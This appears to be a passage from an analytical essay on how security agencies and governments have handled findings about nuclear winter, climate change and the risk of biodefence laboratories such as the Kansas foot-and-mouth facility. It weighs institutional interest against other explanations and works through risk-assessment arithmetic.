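Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, warned that policymakers might take the finding of nuclear winter as a "retroactive rebuke" to everyone responsible for the arms race. Ross (2025), a historian, argues in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally find severe effects, whereas those at the weapons laboratories play them down. The laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that keeps a first strike possible, and nuclear winter undermines that strategy because the smoke from even a successful attack could cause famine in the attacker's own country. Ross is a doctoral candidate at Georgetown University and a fellow at the National Air and Space Museum. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control, published his article.

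Ross's best evidence concerns behaviour rather than results. The weapons laboratories have far more computing power and money than the universities, yet he writes that they don't collaborate with the civilian scientists, who learn of the laboratories' work from conferences and journals. He also quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, speaking to a National Academies committee in 2023. Dubey moved from a question about how soot falls back to Earth to a warning that fear of using nuclear weapons might affect the United States more than its rivals. Ross is right that the warning has nothing to do with soot. But it is one remark by one scientist, who had just said that national security was not his field.

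The results do not fit the claim well. Livermore's 1983 study and some later studies by Livermore and Los Alamos scientists predicted severe cooling. Steven Ghan of Livermore warned of "grave climatic consequences" in 1989. A group at the civilian National Center for Atmospheric Research was among those that found less cooling than TTAPS, and one of the paper's harshest critics was George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who supported arms control. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, disliked the theory and looked for ways to weaken it, but even he wrote that nobody had ruled it out.

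The two laboratories have also disagreed with each other. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs both, paid for the 2018 and 2020 studies, and Livermore found a larger effect than Los Alamos did. Ross cites the Los Alamos paper but not the Livermore one.

Scientists who find severe effects have interests of their own. Their recent funders include the charity Open Philanthropy, a Swiss foreign ministry task force on disarmament and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, and several of their papers end by calling for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral. A funder's views are a reason to check a calculation but don't show that it is wrong.

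Scouras and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, instead attribute the American government's loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, which made a huge nuclear war seem unlikely. They also blame the lack of practical policies, the mixing of science with politics, and the difficulty of reducing the uncertainties. The timing supports this account. If the weapons laboratories' interests had driven events, resistance should have been strongest in the 1980s, when the nuclear winter findings threatened a large military build-up. But the government held hearings and paid for research in that decade, and lost interest after 1991, when the threat to weapons programmes was the end of the Cold War. As Scouras and colleagues concede, however, the end of the Cold War cannot easily explain why interest stayed low in later decades, as India and Pakistan built up their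 arsenals and relations with Russia worsened.

The Applied Physics Laboratory also fits Ross's argument poorly. It does much of its work for the Pentagon, yet its researchers call nuclear winter potentially the most severe consequence of nuclear war and recommend a sustained research programme.

### The reviews of the 2020s

In the defence act for fiscal 2021, Congress ordered the NNSA to commission a new study from the National Academies. Burr writes that the agency had still not issued a contract by June 2022. The National Academies published the report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. In the first phase of the work, the study committee had access to secret information to assess computer models of the smoke from nuclear fires. Outside scientists had lacked such access in the 1980s.

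The committee did no modelling of its own, and its instructions excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions, but did not estimate their effects on the climate. It criticised many earlier studies for assuming arsenals of a size that no longer exists, and thought countries were more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them. As Ross notes, the committee found broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world, but disagreement about whether that much soot would get there. It did not choose between Los Alamos and its critics.

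This caution doesn't seem to come from an agency protecting its programme. The National Academies had appointed to the committee both Katherine Lundquist, a Livermore scientist, and Nicole Lovenduski of the University of Colorado, who had studied what a nuclear war would do to the oceans. The recommendations are more of a problem, because the committee wants the NNSA to convene the experts who will write the war scenarios and to coordinate better maps of urban fuel. These inputs strongly affect the result, and the NNSA also builds the weapons. It does have the classified information and the computers, but a civilian agency could map what burns in a city without knowing anything about warheads.

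The United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war* (1988) found a high risk of global environmental disruption and concluded that the remaining uncertainties were unlikely to overturn that finding. The UN is now conducting its first study since then. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to examine the physical and social effects of nuclear war, and the panel is due to report in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. The United States abstained, and Britain, France and Russia voted against. Neither India nor Pakistan voted for the panel, and scientists have been simulating a war between those two countries since 2007. A government can oppose a study because of its cost or its likely political use, so a vote against the panel does not prove that a government fears the answer, but the states that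 voted against it also passed up a chance to reduce the uncertainty.

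## Climate assessments inside and around the security agencies

Nuclear winter would result from the Pentagon's own weapons, but global warming comes mostly from civilian power stations, vehicles and farms. A defence ministry or an intelligence service can therefore study warming without questioning its main task. If organisational interest explains resistance, these agencies should have accepted warnings about the climate more readily than warnings about fallout or smoke. They generally did, including one of the earliest climate warnings they took up, which turned out to be wrong.

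### The CIA and global cooling

Bad weather in 1972 damaged harvests in the Soviet Union, India, China, Central America and Africa, and the world's grain stocks fell sharply. In 1974 the CIA's Office of Political Research considered what would happen if the climate also turned colder. Its study, *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate*, said that leading climatologists increasingly agreed that the world was cooling, but later mentioned only "a number of climatologists" and only the northern hemisphere. It noted that Arctic ice had spread and that the English growing season had shortened by at least a week since the 1940s. The British climatologist Hubert Lamb had examined 27 forecasting methods and found that 22 predicted cooling for the rest of the century.

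The analysts thought the climate of the nineteenth century might return within two decades. If it did, growing seasons would shorten in Canada, northern Russia and northern China, and the monsoon would fail more often in South Asia. American harvests would probably suffer little. The United States already supplied nearly three-quarters of the world's net grain exports, so in bad years Washington would gain "virtual life and death power over the fate of multitudes of the needy". The analysts also saw dangers for the United States, including mass migration backed by force, nuclear blackmail by hungry powers, and reckless attempts to warm the planet by melting the Arctic ice cap.

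A second CIA paper from the same month, *A Study of Climatological Research as it Pertains to Intelligence Problems*, was more dramatic. It relied on a forecast from the University of Wisconsin, where the climatologist Reid Bryson argued that dust and smoke were blocking sunlight. The paper described a return to the conditions of 1600 to 1850, with droughts, famines and unrest. It became public in 1976, and The Black Vault has a copy. In a newspaper summary reprinted by the Australian magazine Quadrant, India suffers a major drought every four years and 150 million people may starve.

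The world began to warm instead. The evidence for a lasting cooling had been thin at the time, too. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, counted 7 scientific papers from 1965 to 1979 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming. (Some of those papers appeared after 1974, and the northern hemisphere really had cooled a little since the 1940s, so the CIA's analysts had extrapolated a real trend too far rather than invented one.)

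So the agency's analysts gave an alarming claim more credit than it deserved. Organisational interest predicts this, because a colder world would have made food and weather a proper subject for intelligence work and increased American power. But the agency handled the claim with more care than had gone into making it. The Office of Political Research marked its study as not an official CIA position and printed a note that another CIA office, the Office of Economic Research, thought too little was known even to discuss the effects on food supply. Officials who wanted only to inflate a threat would have had no reason to print their colleagues' objection. The second paper questioned whether the agency could depend on climatology at all.

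### JASON, coal and carbon dioxide

JASON is a group of scientists, many of them physicists, who meet each summer to advise the American government, usually on defence. In 1977 several members began studying the climate out of general interest, without a sponsor. Their unclassified study, *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate* (MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues, 1979), went to the Energy Department in April 1979.

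JASON calculated that carbon dioxide in the air would double by about 2035 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4.3 percent a year. At that rate, annual emissions would double about every 16 years and be more than ten times larger by 2035. With slower growth, carbon dioxide would double between 2040 and 2060. The doubling would warm the world by 2 to 3 °C on average, the poles by 10 °C and the equator by only 0.7 °C. Climate specialists considered JASON's model too simple. The group itself advised that it was "not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions".

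The finding was more awkward for the Energy Department than for the Pentagon. In July 1979 President Carter proposed spending $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and shale, which releases more carbon dioxide than burning the usual mix of fuels. Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who led the JASON study, attacked the plan in the Washington Post. An assistant secretary at the department had suggested that the new fuels would add an insignificant amount, only about 1 percent, to the world's emissions in 1990. The ecologist George Woodwell answered that very little analysis supported allowing any increase.

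*Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) describes these exchanges and what followed. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who had read MacDonald's article, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. An Academy panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney looked for any overlooked effect that might make the warming negligible and found none. In June 1980 Congress passed a law that subsidised synthetic fuels and ordered the Academy to study their effect on the climate.

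The clearest attempt to discourage discussion of the subject came from the White House. In April 1980 Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, read a draft report by the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House office. He wrote to the council's chairman that it was "a serious disservice to the public" to spread concern about such speculative hazards. The council published a revised version in January 1981, seven months after the fuel law passed. Press's letter does not prove that he caused the delay, but in it he linked his objection to the nation's energy and inflation problems as well as to the science.

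The Energy Department, by contrast, supported the Academy's study when it ran short of money in 1981. One of its officials hoped the study would increase American influence over research abroad. The department was promoting coal while paying for research on the harm coal might do, a dual mandate like the Atomic Energy Commission's. It obstructed research much less than the Commission had, perhaps because the expected harm was decades away and no ranchers or parents were suing.

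### The dispute over *Changing Climate*

The Academy published its study, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983. William Nierenberg chaired the committee. He was a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, directed NATO's scientific affairs, run the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and co-written the JASON report. Specialists wrote the chapters, and the study included a 90-page synthesis of them.

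In their 2008 article *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss*, the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of using the synthesis to play down what the scientists had found. They argued that scientists were moving towards agreement that warming was a serious problem, but that Nierenberg, who thought people would adapt, sided with the committee's two economists and took the most hopeful view wherever the evidence was uncertain. They also suggested that politics had influenced him. He had advised President Reagan's transition team, and in 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which defended Reagan's missile defence plans and later disputed global warming.

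The reply came from Nierenberg's son, daughter and son-in-law, who had an obvious interest in his reputation, but much of what they found in the committee's papers can be checked. They report that a staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote the synthesis, with some editing by the chairman. Congress had asked for a study of economic and social effects, so economists had to take part. The Academy's climate board chose Nierenberg before Reagan won the 1980 election. Most reviewers of the draft synthesis liked it, and the two who objected most strongly wanted opposite changes. One thought the committee had missed a chance to calm people's "extreme visions" of climate change. The other, the nuclear engineer Alvin Weinberg, thought its message was "let's cool it" and wanted it to recommend nuclear power. The historians had cited only Weinberg's review.

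One sentence in the synthesis provides a good test of the charge. Scientists then expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the committee wrote that the lower end was more probable. The historians claimed that Nierenberg had inserted this without evidence. His family traced it to a chapter by a panel under Gunter Weller, which had compared past warming with past carbon dioxide. Each doubling of the gas produces about the same warming, S, so

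$$\text{warming so far} = S \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)$$

where C is the present concentration and C<sub>0</sub> the concentration before industry. In the early 1980s C was about 340 parts per million. If C<sub>0</sub> was 300, the world had gone through 0.18 of a doubling, but if it was 265, as another chapter suggested, the figure was 0.36. The same observed warming then implies a value of S only half as large. The panel concluded that S must be below about 3 °C if C<sub>0</sub> was well below 300 and nothing else had affected the temperature.

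So the sentence had a source, and the historians were wrong on that point, but the source was weak. Charney's panel had already warned that the oceans might delay warming by decades, and if they did, the warming so far would understate S. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, put its best estimate of S at 3 °C, in the middle of the old range.

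The committee's policy advice was also typical of its time. Two days before *Changing Climate* appeared, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a more alarming report, but it did not recommend cutting emissions either.

| Report | When carbon dioxide doubles | Other forecasts | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 1979 | About 2035, or 2040–60 with slower growth in fuel use | 2–3 °C of warming per doubling | Too early for far-reaching action |
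| EPA, 1983 | About 2060 | More than 5 °C of warming and 48–380 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 | Prepare to adapt; a ban on coal and shale oil would help but is not feasible |
| *Changing Climate*, 1983 | About 2070 | About 70 cm of sea-level rise in 100 years | More research; no immediate change in fuel use |

Much of the difference in dates came from economics rather than physics. The economist William Nordhaus ran a model with low, medium and high values for population, growth and fuel prices instead of assuming that past growth would continue. His projected emissions rose more slowly as a result.

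The defence has weaknesses. Nierenberg's family could not find the draft that the reviewers read or the committee's reply to them, so nobody knows which criticisms changed the text. Their main witness, the committee's executive secretary John Perry, was writing 24 years later about a report he had helped to produce. According to the minutes, the committee also agreed in March 1982 that "talk about mitigation is premature", a year before the draft chapters were complete. This suggests that the caution came from the whole group rather than from its chairman, but also that the group settled its policy position before it had all its evidence.

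The charge that one man misrepresented his colleagues therefore looks unproven, and several of its details are wrong. The broader complaint that the tone of *Changing Climate* made delay seem comfortable is a matter of judgment, though the executive summary did warn, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined." The Reagan administration still used the report to dismiss the EPA's. Politicians can use a cautious assessment this way even when it was written in good faith.

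### The Pentagon's scenario of 2003

The next notable warning from a security agency was again about cold, this time caused by global warming. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit for long-range thinking, hired Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall of the consulting firm Global Business Network to describe a sudden change in the climate and what it would mean for American security.

Schwartz and Randall (2003) based the scenario in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* on a cold spell about 8,200 years ago, according to WBUR's *Abrupt Climate Change* (2004), an American radio programme. A current in the Atlantic carries warm water north, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks. Melting ice and extra rain can dilute the salt water so that it no longer sinks, and the current then slows or stops. In their scenario, this happens from 2010, average temperatures fall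 by up to about 3 °C in northern Europe, Asia and North America, and countries fight over food, water and energy.

The report's first page gives the objections of climate scientists consulted for it. The scientists thought the changes it described would probably affect a few regions rather than the whole globe, and might well be much smaller. The report, which was neither classified nor a forecast, became public in early February 2004. After the London *Observer* wrote about it later that month, other newspapers described it as a classified forecast. Knowbodies' *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (2004), a blog post from that week, notes that both the report's writers and Pentagon officials called the events extremely unlikely.

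It is reasonable for a defence ministry to imagine unlikely disasters. A Pentagon office paid outsiders to write the climate scenario and let the public read it, even though the office's own advisers thought the event improbable. The Pentagon's targeting staff, by contrast, refused to count fire damage because nobody could predict it exactly. The climate scenario gave the armed forces more to prepare for, while counting fire damage would have meant changing how the targeting staff did its work.

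### Suppression from above

By the 2010s, American defence and intelligence officials regularly listed climate change among the things that could worsen conflicts. Since then, most of the obstruction has come from the politicians who oversee them.

In June 2019 Rod Schoonover, a senior analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, prepared written testimony for the House Intelligence Committee warning that the effects of climate change could be "possibly catastrophic". The Washington Post reported that White House officials objected to the section on science and, when the bureau refused to remove it, did not let him submit the document. He was allowed to speak at the hearing. The New York Times published a draft with comments from the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. One comment was that a consensus of peer-reviewed literature "has nothing to do with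 truth". Schoonover resigned the following month.

The agency and its political superiors behaved differently. The bureau defended the finding despite some harm to itself, and the intelligence agencies had included climate change in their public threat assessment that January, under the same president. The White House used its control over publication against the finding. The margin comment also in effect set a stricter standard, because an analyst has almost nothing to cite if an official rejects agreement among published studies as evidence.

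In March 2025, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment omitted climate change for the first time in more than a decade. Senator Angus King asked Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, whether she had ordered the omission. She said she didn't recall giving such an instruction and that the assessment focused on the most direct and serious threats. Ranking a missile aimed at an American city above slow sea-level rise is defensible, but she cited no new evidence that the climate had become less dangerous.

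The same month, the Pentagon cancelled 91 research projects, including studies of climate hazards and migration, and said this would save more than 30 million dollars in the first year. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". The cuts covered social science in general, not just climate research. The saving was less than one ten-thousandth of the defence budget, which makes cost a weak explanation. Without the studies, officials will know less about a risk they already call uncertain or unimportant, so the political leadership fails the fourth test.

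Two bodies with different tasks dropped the subject of climate change within weeks of each other, two months after a new president took office, while most of their staff and data stayed the same. This would be expected if the pressure came from above. It is hard to explain by the agencies' own interests, because climate change had been bringing them more work.

### The Energy Department's climate report

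The Energy Department went further in July 2025, when it issued a report with a rival finding instead of only withholding one. Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a critic of climate policy, chose five researchers known for rejecting the mainstream view of global warming. One of them, Steven Koonin, had once chaired JASON. They wrote the report in private, without asking for public comment beforehand, and the department did not name the report's reviewers. The EPA then used the report to justify its proposal to repeal the 2009 endangerment finding, the official decision that greenhouse gases threaten human health and the basis for federal limits on emissions.

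The National Academies answered in September with a study they funded themselves. *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate* (Waldman and Harvey, 2025) reports that the study's 16 authors received evidence from more than 200 people and organisations, including over 600 peer-reviewed articles. They concluded that the 2009 decision was correct, that the evidence for it had grown stronger, and that the harm to health and welfare was "beyond scientific dispute". They did not cite the Energy Department's report directly because it was still a draft.

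The Academies also chose their own panel, and James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, called the study a "blatant partisan act" before it came out. But the panel included a former consultant to oil companies and a man who had worked for Chevron, and one of the study's reviewers had led the government's ocean and weather agency in Trump's first term. Panel members had to disclose conflicts of interest. Readers can therefore judge the Academies' process in a way they couldn't judge the department's. The study also carried some risk for the Academies, whose leaders had warned staff that federal cuts might eliminate about 250 of their 1,100 jobs.

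On the day the study appeared, a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled on a lawsuit by two environmental groups. American law requires outside committees to work in the open when they advise the government. The department argued that the law did not apply because its five authors had only reviewed the literature. Young said this argument "borders on sophistry", because the authors had recommended a new approach to climate policy. However, he refused to stop the EPA from considering the report, as Harvey and Waldman (2025) explain in *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. He ruled only on how officials had produced the report and did not assess its science. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, mainly on legal grounds.

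A team of critics can be a useful check on an assessment, so commissioning a minority view is not in itself resistance. But the secretary picked only critics, and the EPA relied on their draft before outside scientists had criticised it. Officials would hardly have accepted an alarming report produced the same way, which is the main sign of a double standard.

### The British assessment of ecosystem collapse

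Politicians who accept climate science can also hold back an assessment. In 2025 British officials completed a national security assessment of what would happen if the world's major ecosystems failed. Newspapers reported that the prime minister's office had stopped the assessment's planned release that autumn because it was too bleak. The government published it in January 2026, after campaigners requested it under freedom of information law.

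According to the assessment, every ecosystem critical to Britain was on the way to collapse, and there was a realistic possibility that northern forests and South-East Asian coral reefs would start to collapse from 2030. Britain imports much of its food, so the damage could cause shortages and high prices there. It could also affect Britain through migration and conflict abroad.

This is weaker evidence of resistance than the American examples. The document did come out after a delay of months, and ministers may want time to prepare a response to a frightening report. The account of why they delayed it rests on unnamed sources. Still, the officials who worked on security were willing to publish, and the reported objection was to how the findings would sound, not whether they were true.

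### Emissions from the armed forces

The security agencies do well on the four tests in most of these cases. Their public statements about the climate roughly matched what their own analysts wrote, they published JASON's study and the 2003 scenario, and they paid for research. When they failed to apply a fair standard, as the CIA did over cooling, they were too ready to believe bad news. But they could accept all of these findings without having to shrink. Military greenhouse gas emissions are a better test, because limits on them could restrict flying, sailing and training.

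At the Kyoto climate conference in 1997, the American delegation worked with military officers to protect the armed forces from the new limits. Governments agreed that national totals need not include emissions from multilateral military operations under the United Nations Charter or from fuel for international flights and shipping. Stuart Eizenstat, who led the delegation, told the Senate the next year that the Defense Department had got everything it asked for. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no such exemption, but many governments still report little about their military emissions.

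The Pentagon won this exemption for its operations while accepting that emissions warm the planet, much as Weinberger accepted the basic mechanism of nuclear winter and kept his weapons programme. A country may have good reasons to exempt its armed forces from limits on emissions, since a navy can't stop a rescue mission when its fuel allowance runs out. The amount is also modest. The political scientist Neta Crawford estimated the department's 2017 emissions at 59 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than Sweden's but only about 1 percent of the American total. But neither argument justifies leaving the emissions out of the count, because a government can measure them without limiting them.

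The armed forces have been more willing to save fuel when it helped them fight. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents attacked the convoys that carried fuel to American bases, so commanders asked for solar panels and more efficient generators to reduce the number of trucks they needed.

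## Outside reviews of biodefence laboratories and threat models

Most climate findings did not affect the security agencies' main work. Biodefence agencies are in a more awkward position, because a laboratory that studies dangerous germs to protect people and livestock can also let those germs escape. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, pigs and sheep, escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England and infected nearby farms. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the escape among past accidents when it studied the environmental effects of a new laboratory of its own.

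The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility was to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. The United States had not had an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929, and the government had kept research on the live virus off the mainland since 1937. In January 2009 DHS chose a site at Kansas State University in Manhattan, Kansas. About a tenth of the country's cattle lived within 200 miles of it. GAO's *Biological Research* (2009) reported that nearly every animal exposed to the virus catches it, and criticised how DHS had judged the danger of working with it on the mainland.

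Congress then used the fiscal 2010 spending law to bar DHS from committing construction money until the department had assessed the risk at the Kansas site and the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

### The first estimate

DHS's contractors modelled how the virus could get from the laboratory to a farm. They considered escapes through the air, in liquid or solid waste, and on contaminated clothing and objects (fomites), and estimated how likely each kind of escape was to infect an animal outside. A second model predicted how the disease would spread, mainly through the sales barns where farmers auction cattle, and a third estimated the cost of the damage.

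In July 2010 DHS wrote that the laboratory posed "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) gave a very different reading of the same numbers. DHS had estimated the escape routes separately but had not combined them over the laboratory's expected life of 50 years. If route i has a chance p<sub>i</sub> of starting an outbreak each year, and the routes are independent, the chance of at least one outbreak in 50 years is

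$$P_{50} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)^{50}$$

Combined in this way, DHS's estimates came to nearly 70 percent, with damage of 9 to 50 billion dollars.

The 70 percent figure comes from adding up DHS's own estimates, though people often quote it as the Council's. Congress had not asked the Council to produce an estimate, as Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) reported. The reviewers thought the true risk could be well above 70 percent. DHS had left out the daily washing of the animal pens, which throws virus into the air. It had also assumed that officials could find and cull 120 to 720 infected herds a day, which the reviewers did not believe. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, the last chapter of the review, adds that DHS overlooked the university's veterinary clinics next door, which treat many sick animals, and a football stadium nearby. The designers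 had also left out backup air filters, partly to save money.

The reviewers agreed with DHS that human error was the most likely cause of an escape, that cattle near the site mattered more than virus drifting far on the wind, and that the country needed a laboratory of this kind. DHS's idea of comparing the laboratory with outside sources of infection was also sensible, since a country without good diagnosis and vaccines would suffer more if the virus arrived by other means. But DHS had not estimated how likely such an arrival was, so it had nothing to compare the laboratory with.

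### From 70 percent to 0.11 percent

In 2011 Congress blocked the construction money again. DHS now had to complete half the design work and submit a new assessment that corrected the faults, quantified the overall risk over 50 years and explained how to reduce it. It also had to hire the Council for another review.

DHS delivered the new assessment in February 2012. This time the contractors used event trees, diagrams that follow an accident and branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail. They analysed 142 events and estimated the combined chance of an accidental release at 0.11 percent over 50 years. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) confirms both this figure and the earlier 70 percent.

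A 50-year chance P corresponds to a constant yearly chance of

$$p = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/50}$$

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | About 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance each year | 2.4% | 0.002% |
| Equivalent to one event in | 42 years | 46,000 years |
| Leading causes | Fomites, and workers without respirators | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The yearly risk had fallen about 1,100-fold in less than two years. The 50-year chance had fallen only about 640-fold, from 70 percent to 0.11 percent, because it cannot exceed 100 percent and so rises more slowly than the yearly risk. The 70 percent figure covers outbreaks from the two most dangerous routes, while the 0.11 percent figure covers releases from 142 events. Since the second list is longer and a release doesn't always cause an outbreak, the second figure should if anything have been higher.

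The difference affects the decision whether to build. If an outbreak costs 9 to 50 billion dollars, a 70 percent chance of one is an expected loss of 6 to 35 billion dollars, several times the price of the laboratory. At a 0.11 percent chance, the expected loss is 10 to 55 million dollars.

Some of the fall may have been real. By then the engineers had completed 65 percent of the design, and the reviewers found their plans sound. The design included a section hardened against winds of up to 228 miles an hour. DHS also now assumed that everyone working with infected animals would wear a respirator. In the 2010 assessment, workers carrying the virus out in their noses had accounted for about half of the 70 percent. Removing that route entirely would cut the yearly risk roughly in half, so the other changes would have to account for a further reduction by a factor of more than 500.

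### Why the reviewers rejected the new figure

The National Research Council's second committee commended DHS for greatly improving its method but objected to the numbers used in the event trees. For one common type of spill, the assumed amount of virus was too low by at least a factor of 100. For virus in the air of the animal rooms, the contractors had used two studies and passed over at least four others that found much more. In at least one pathway, the contractors also assumed, with little evidence, that the laboratory's staff would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled people in similar places.

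An event tree multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too, as in the soot estimates for nuclear winter. If three inputs were each too low by a factor of ten, that would explain almost the whole gap between the two assessments.

DHS also treated every failure as independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if a power cut disables both once in ten thousand attempts, a double failure is about a hundred times more likely.

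The contractors assumed a failure rate of 2.5 percent for respirators and cited a study of mask use after Hurricane Katrina. The reviewers replied that the study had found a rate of around 75 percent. Elsewhere in the same chapter they give a published rate of about 25 percent, so they may have confused the share of people who wore the mask correctly with the share who didn't. They also doubted that respirators were necessary, because experiments at Plum Island and Pirbright had found that showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers carrying a couple of strains of the disease between animals. That criticism also weakens the 70 percent figure, because about half of it came from workers without respirators.

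Some mistakes made the laboratory look more dangerous. The contractors had used a measure of earthquake shaking suited to taller buildings, which made the hazard look perhaps 20 times too likely, and had not allowed for the strength of the planned building. But DHS had put the risk from natural disasters at about 20 times that from all ordinary accidents combined, which implies that human error and equipment failure would cause only about one release in a million years. At that rate, twenty such laboratories would together have one release every 50,000 years on average, yet Pirbright had had an escape five years earlier. A new laboratory should do better than Pirbright, which had old, leaking drains, but nobody had evidence that it would do that much better.

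The reviewers concluded that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects". They did not estimate the risk themselves, because their instructions excluded that and any judgment on the choice of site. The formula for flawed arguments, from the discussion of why catastrophic risks are easy to dispute, shows roughly how the chance of a flawed assessment changes DHS's figure. If a reader gives the assessment a 50 percent chance of being sound, and puts the 50-year risk at 10 percent if it isn't, the overall risk is about 5 percent, or some 46 times DHS's figure.

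### What the condition on construction money achieved

Because of the two laws, DHS produced a risk assessment for the site and then a better one, and the public could read what was wrong with both. Criticism alone might not have achieved this. DHS paid for the reviews under contract, but the reviewers still rejected its work twice.

But neither law required the National Research Council to approve anything, so even a damning review met the requirement for a review. The 2011 law, whose text the Council reprinted, released the money once DHS had met the design target and submitted a new assessment. *NBAF's Real Risk Is Still Anyone's Guess* (Ziegler, 2012) reported that the project's expected cost had reached 1.14 billion dollars by June 2012. The title was fair, because after two assessments and two reviews, no independent body had produced its own risk estimate to compare with DHS's. Congress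 later paid for construction, and the Agriculture Department, which took over the laboratory from DHS, opened the building in May 2023.

A similar review at Fort Detrick, an Army research centre in Maryland, came too late to affect the Army's decision in February 2007 to build new laboratories there. According to the National Research Council, Congress ordered the outside review later, when residents complained that nobody had properly considered the danger to them. The reviewers trusted the Army's safety procedures but calculated that an accident could expose people to much more than the Army had estimated, according to Safety+Health's *Research council issues report on Army biocontainment labs*. At both sites, reviewers thought better of the safety arrangements than of the assessments meant to prove them safe. A poor assessment leaves the public without good evidence that a laboratory is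 safe, even though it doesn't show that the laboratory is dangerous.

### Was DHS resisting?

DHS did not hide the evidence. It gave the reviewers its designs and accepted most of their early advice on how to carry out the first assessment. It also answered their questions in writing and attached the answers to the second assessment. The Council showed DHS the 2010 review before publication so that DHS could check it for secrets, and the committee then reworded a few passages that readers might misunderstand. Nothing suggests that DHS used the check to weaken the findings.

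DHS's record is worse on the standard of proof. The reviewers found that its contractors sometimes chose the input that gave the lowest risk when other data gave a higher one, and described optimistic values as conservative. The overstated earthquake risk is evidence that they did not deliberately lower every number, but the errors about everyday work, which DHS would be responsible for, mostly favoured DHS. The "extremely low risk" letter is a related failure, because DHS had not done the sum that would have shown its description to be wrong. The figures were not secret; they were in the assessment that DHS had just handed over.

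DHS also failed to study the most important uncertainty, which was how often people in the laboratory make mistakes. It had run Plum Island since 2003 and could have looked at how often they did so there. The reviewers wanted DHS to use experience from comparable laboratories and to test how much its results changed under different assumptions, but it did neither adequately.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. In a 2011 letter about another Army laboratory, the National Academies noted that agencies had struggled with these assessments because no general framework for them existed. The 2012 committee was less forgiving. It thought risk analysis was mature enough for the committee's expectations to be "customary and attainable". The National Research Council explained that DHS had also misread the earlier review, and so assessed only the risks of handling large animals in the building's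 highest-containment rooms. Those rooms were meant for germs that can kill people and have no treatment, such as Nipah virus. As a result, DHS gave far more attention to a disease of cattle than to the germs that could cause a catastrophe for people.

### A model of attackers who never change their minds

DHS had a second dispute with the Council over how DHS modelled the threat of bioterrorism. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the danger from biological weapons. According to the National Research Council, DHS finished the first in January 2006 and asked the Council to suggest improvements to its methods. The model ranked 28 biological agents by the harm terrorists might do with them, using a method that the National Academies traced to nuclear reactor safety.

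DHS's analysts put the attacker's decisions into the event tree as probabilities supplied by experts, just as engineers in a reactor study estimate how often a pump or a valve fails. But unlike a pump or a valve, an attacker may respond to the government's defences by choosing a different weapon.

In a hypothetical example, experts think that an attacker is 70 percent likely to choose germ A and 30 percent likely to choose germ B, and that either attack would work half the time. The government is considering a vaccine that protects only against A.

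| Path through the tree | Chance | Deaths without the vaccine | Deaths with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A, attack works | 0.35 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chooses A, attack fails | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses B, attack works | 0.15 | 600 | 600 |
| Chooses B, attack fails | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each chance by the deaths and adding gives 440 expected deaths without the vaccine and 125 with it, so the vaccine appears to save 315 lives. But if the attacker learns of the vaccine and switches to B, expected deaths are 300 and the vaccine saves only 140. In that case, the fixed tree's estimate is more than twice the correct figure. The estimate can also be too low, because if the vaccine persuades the attacker to give up altogether, it saves all 440.

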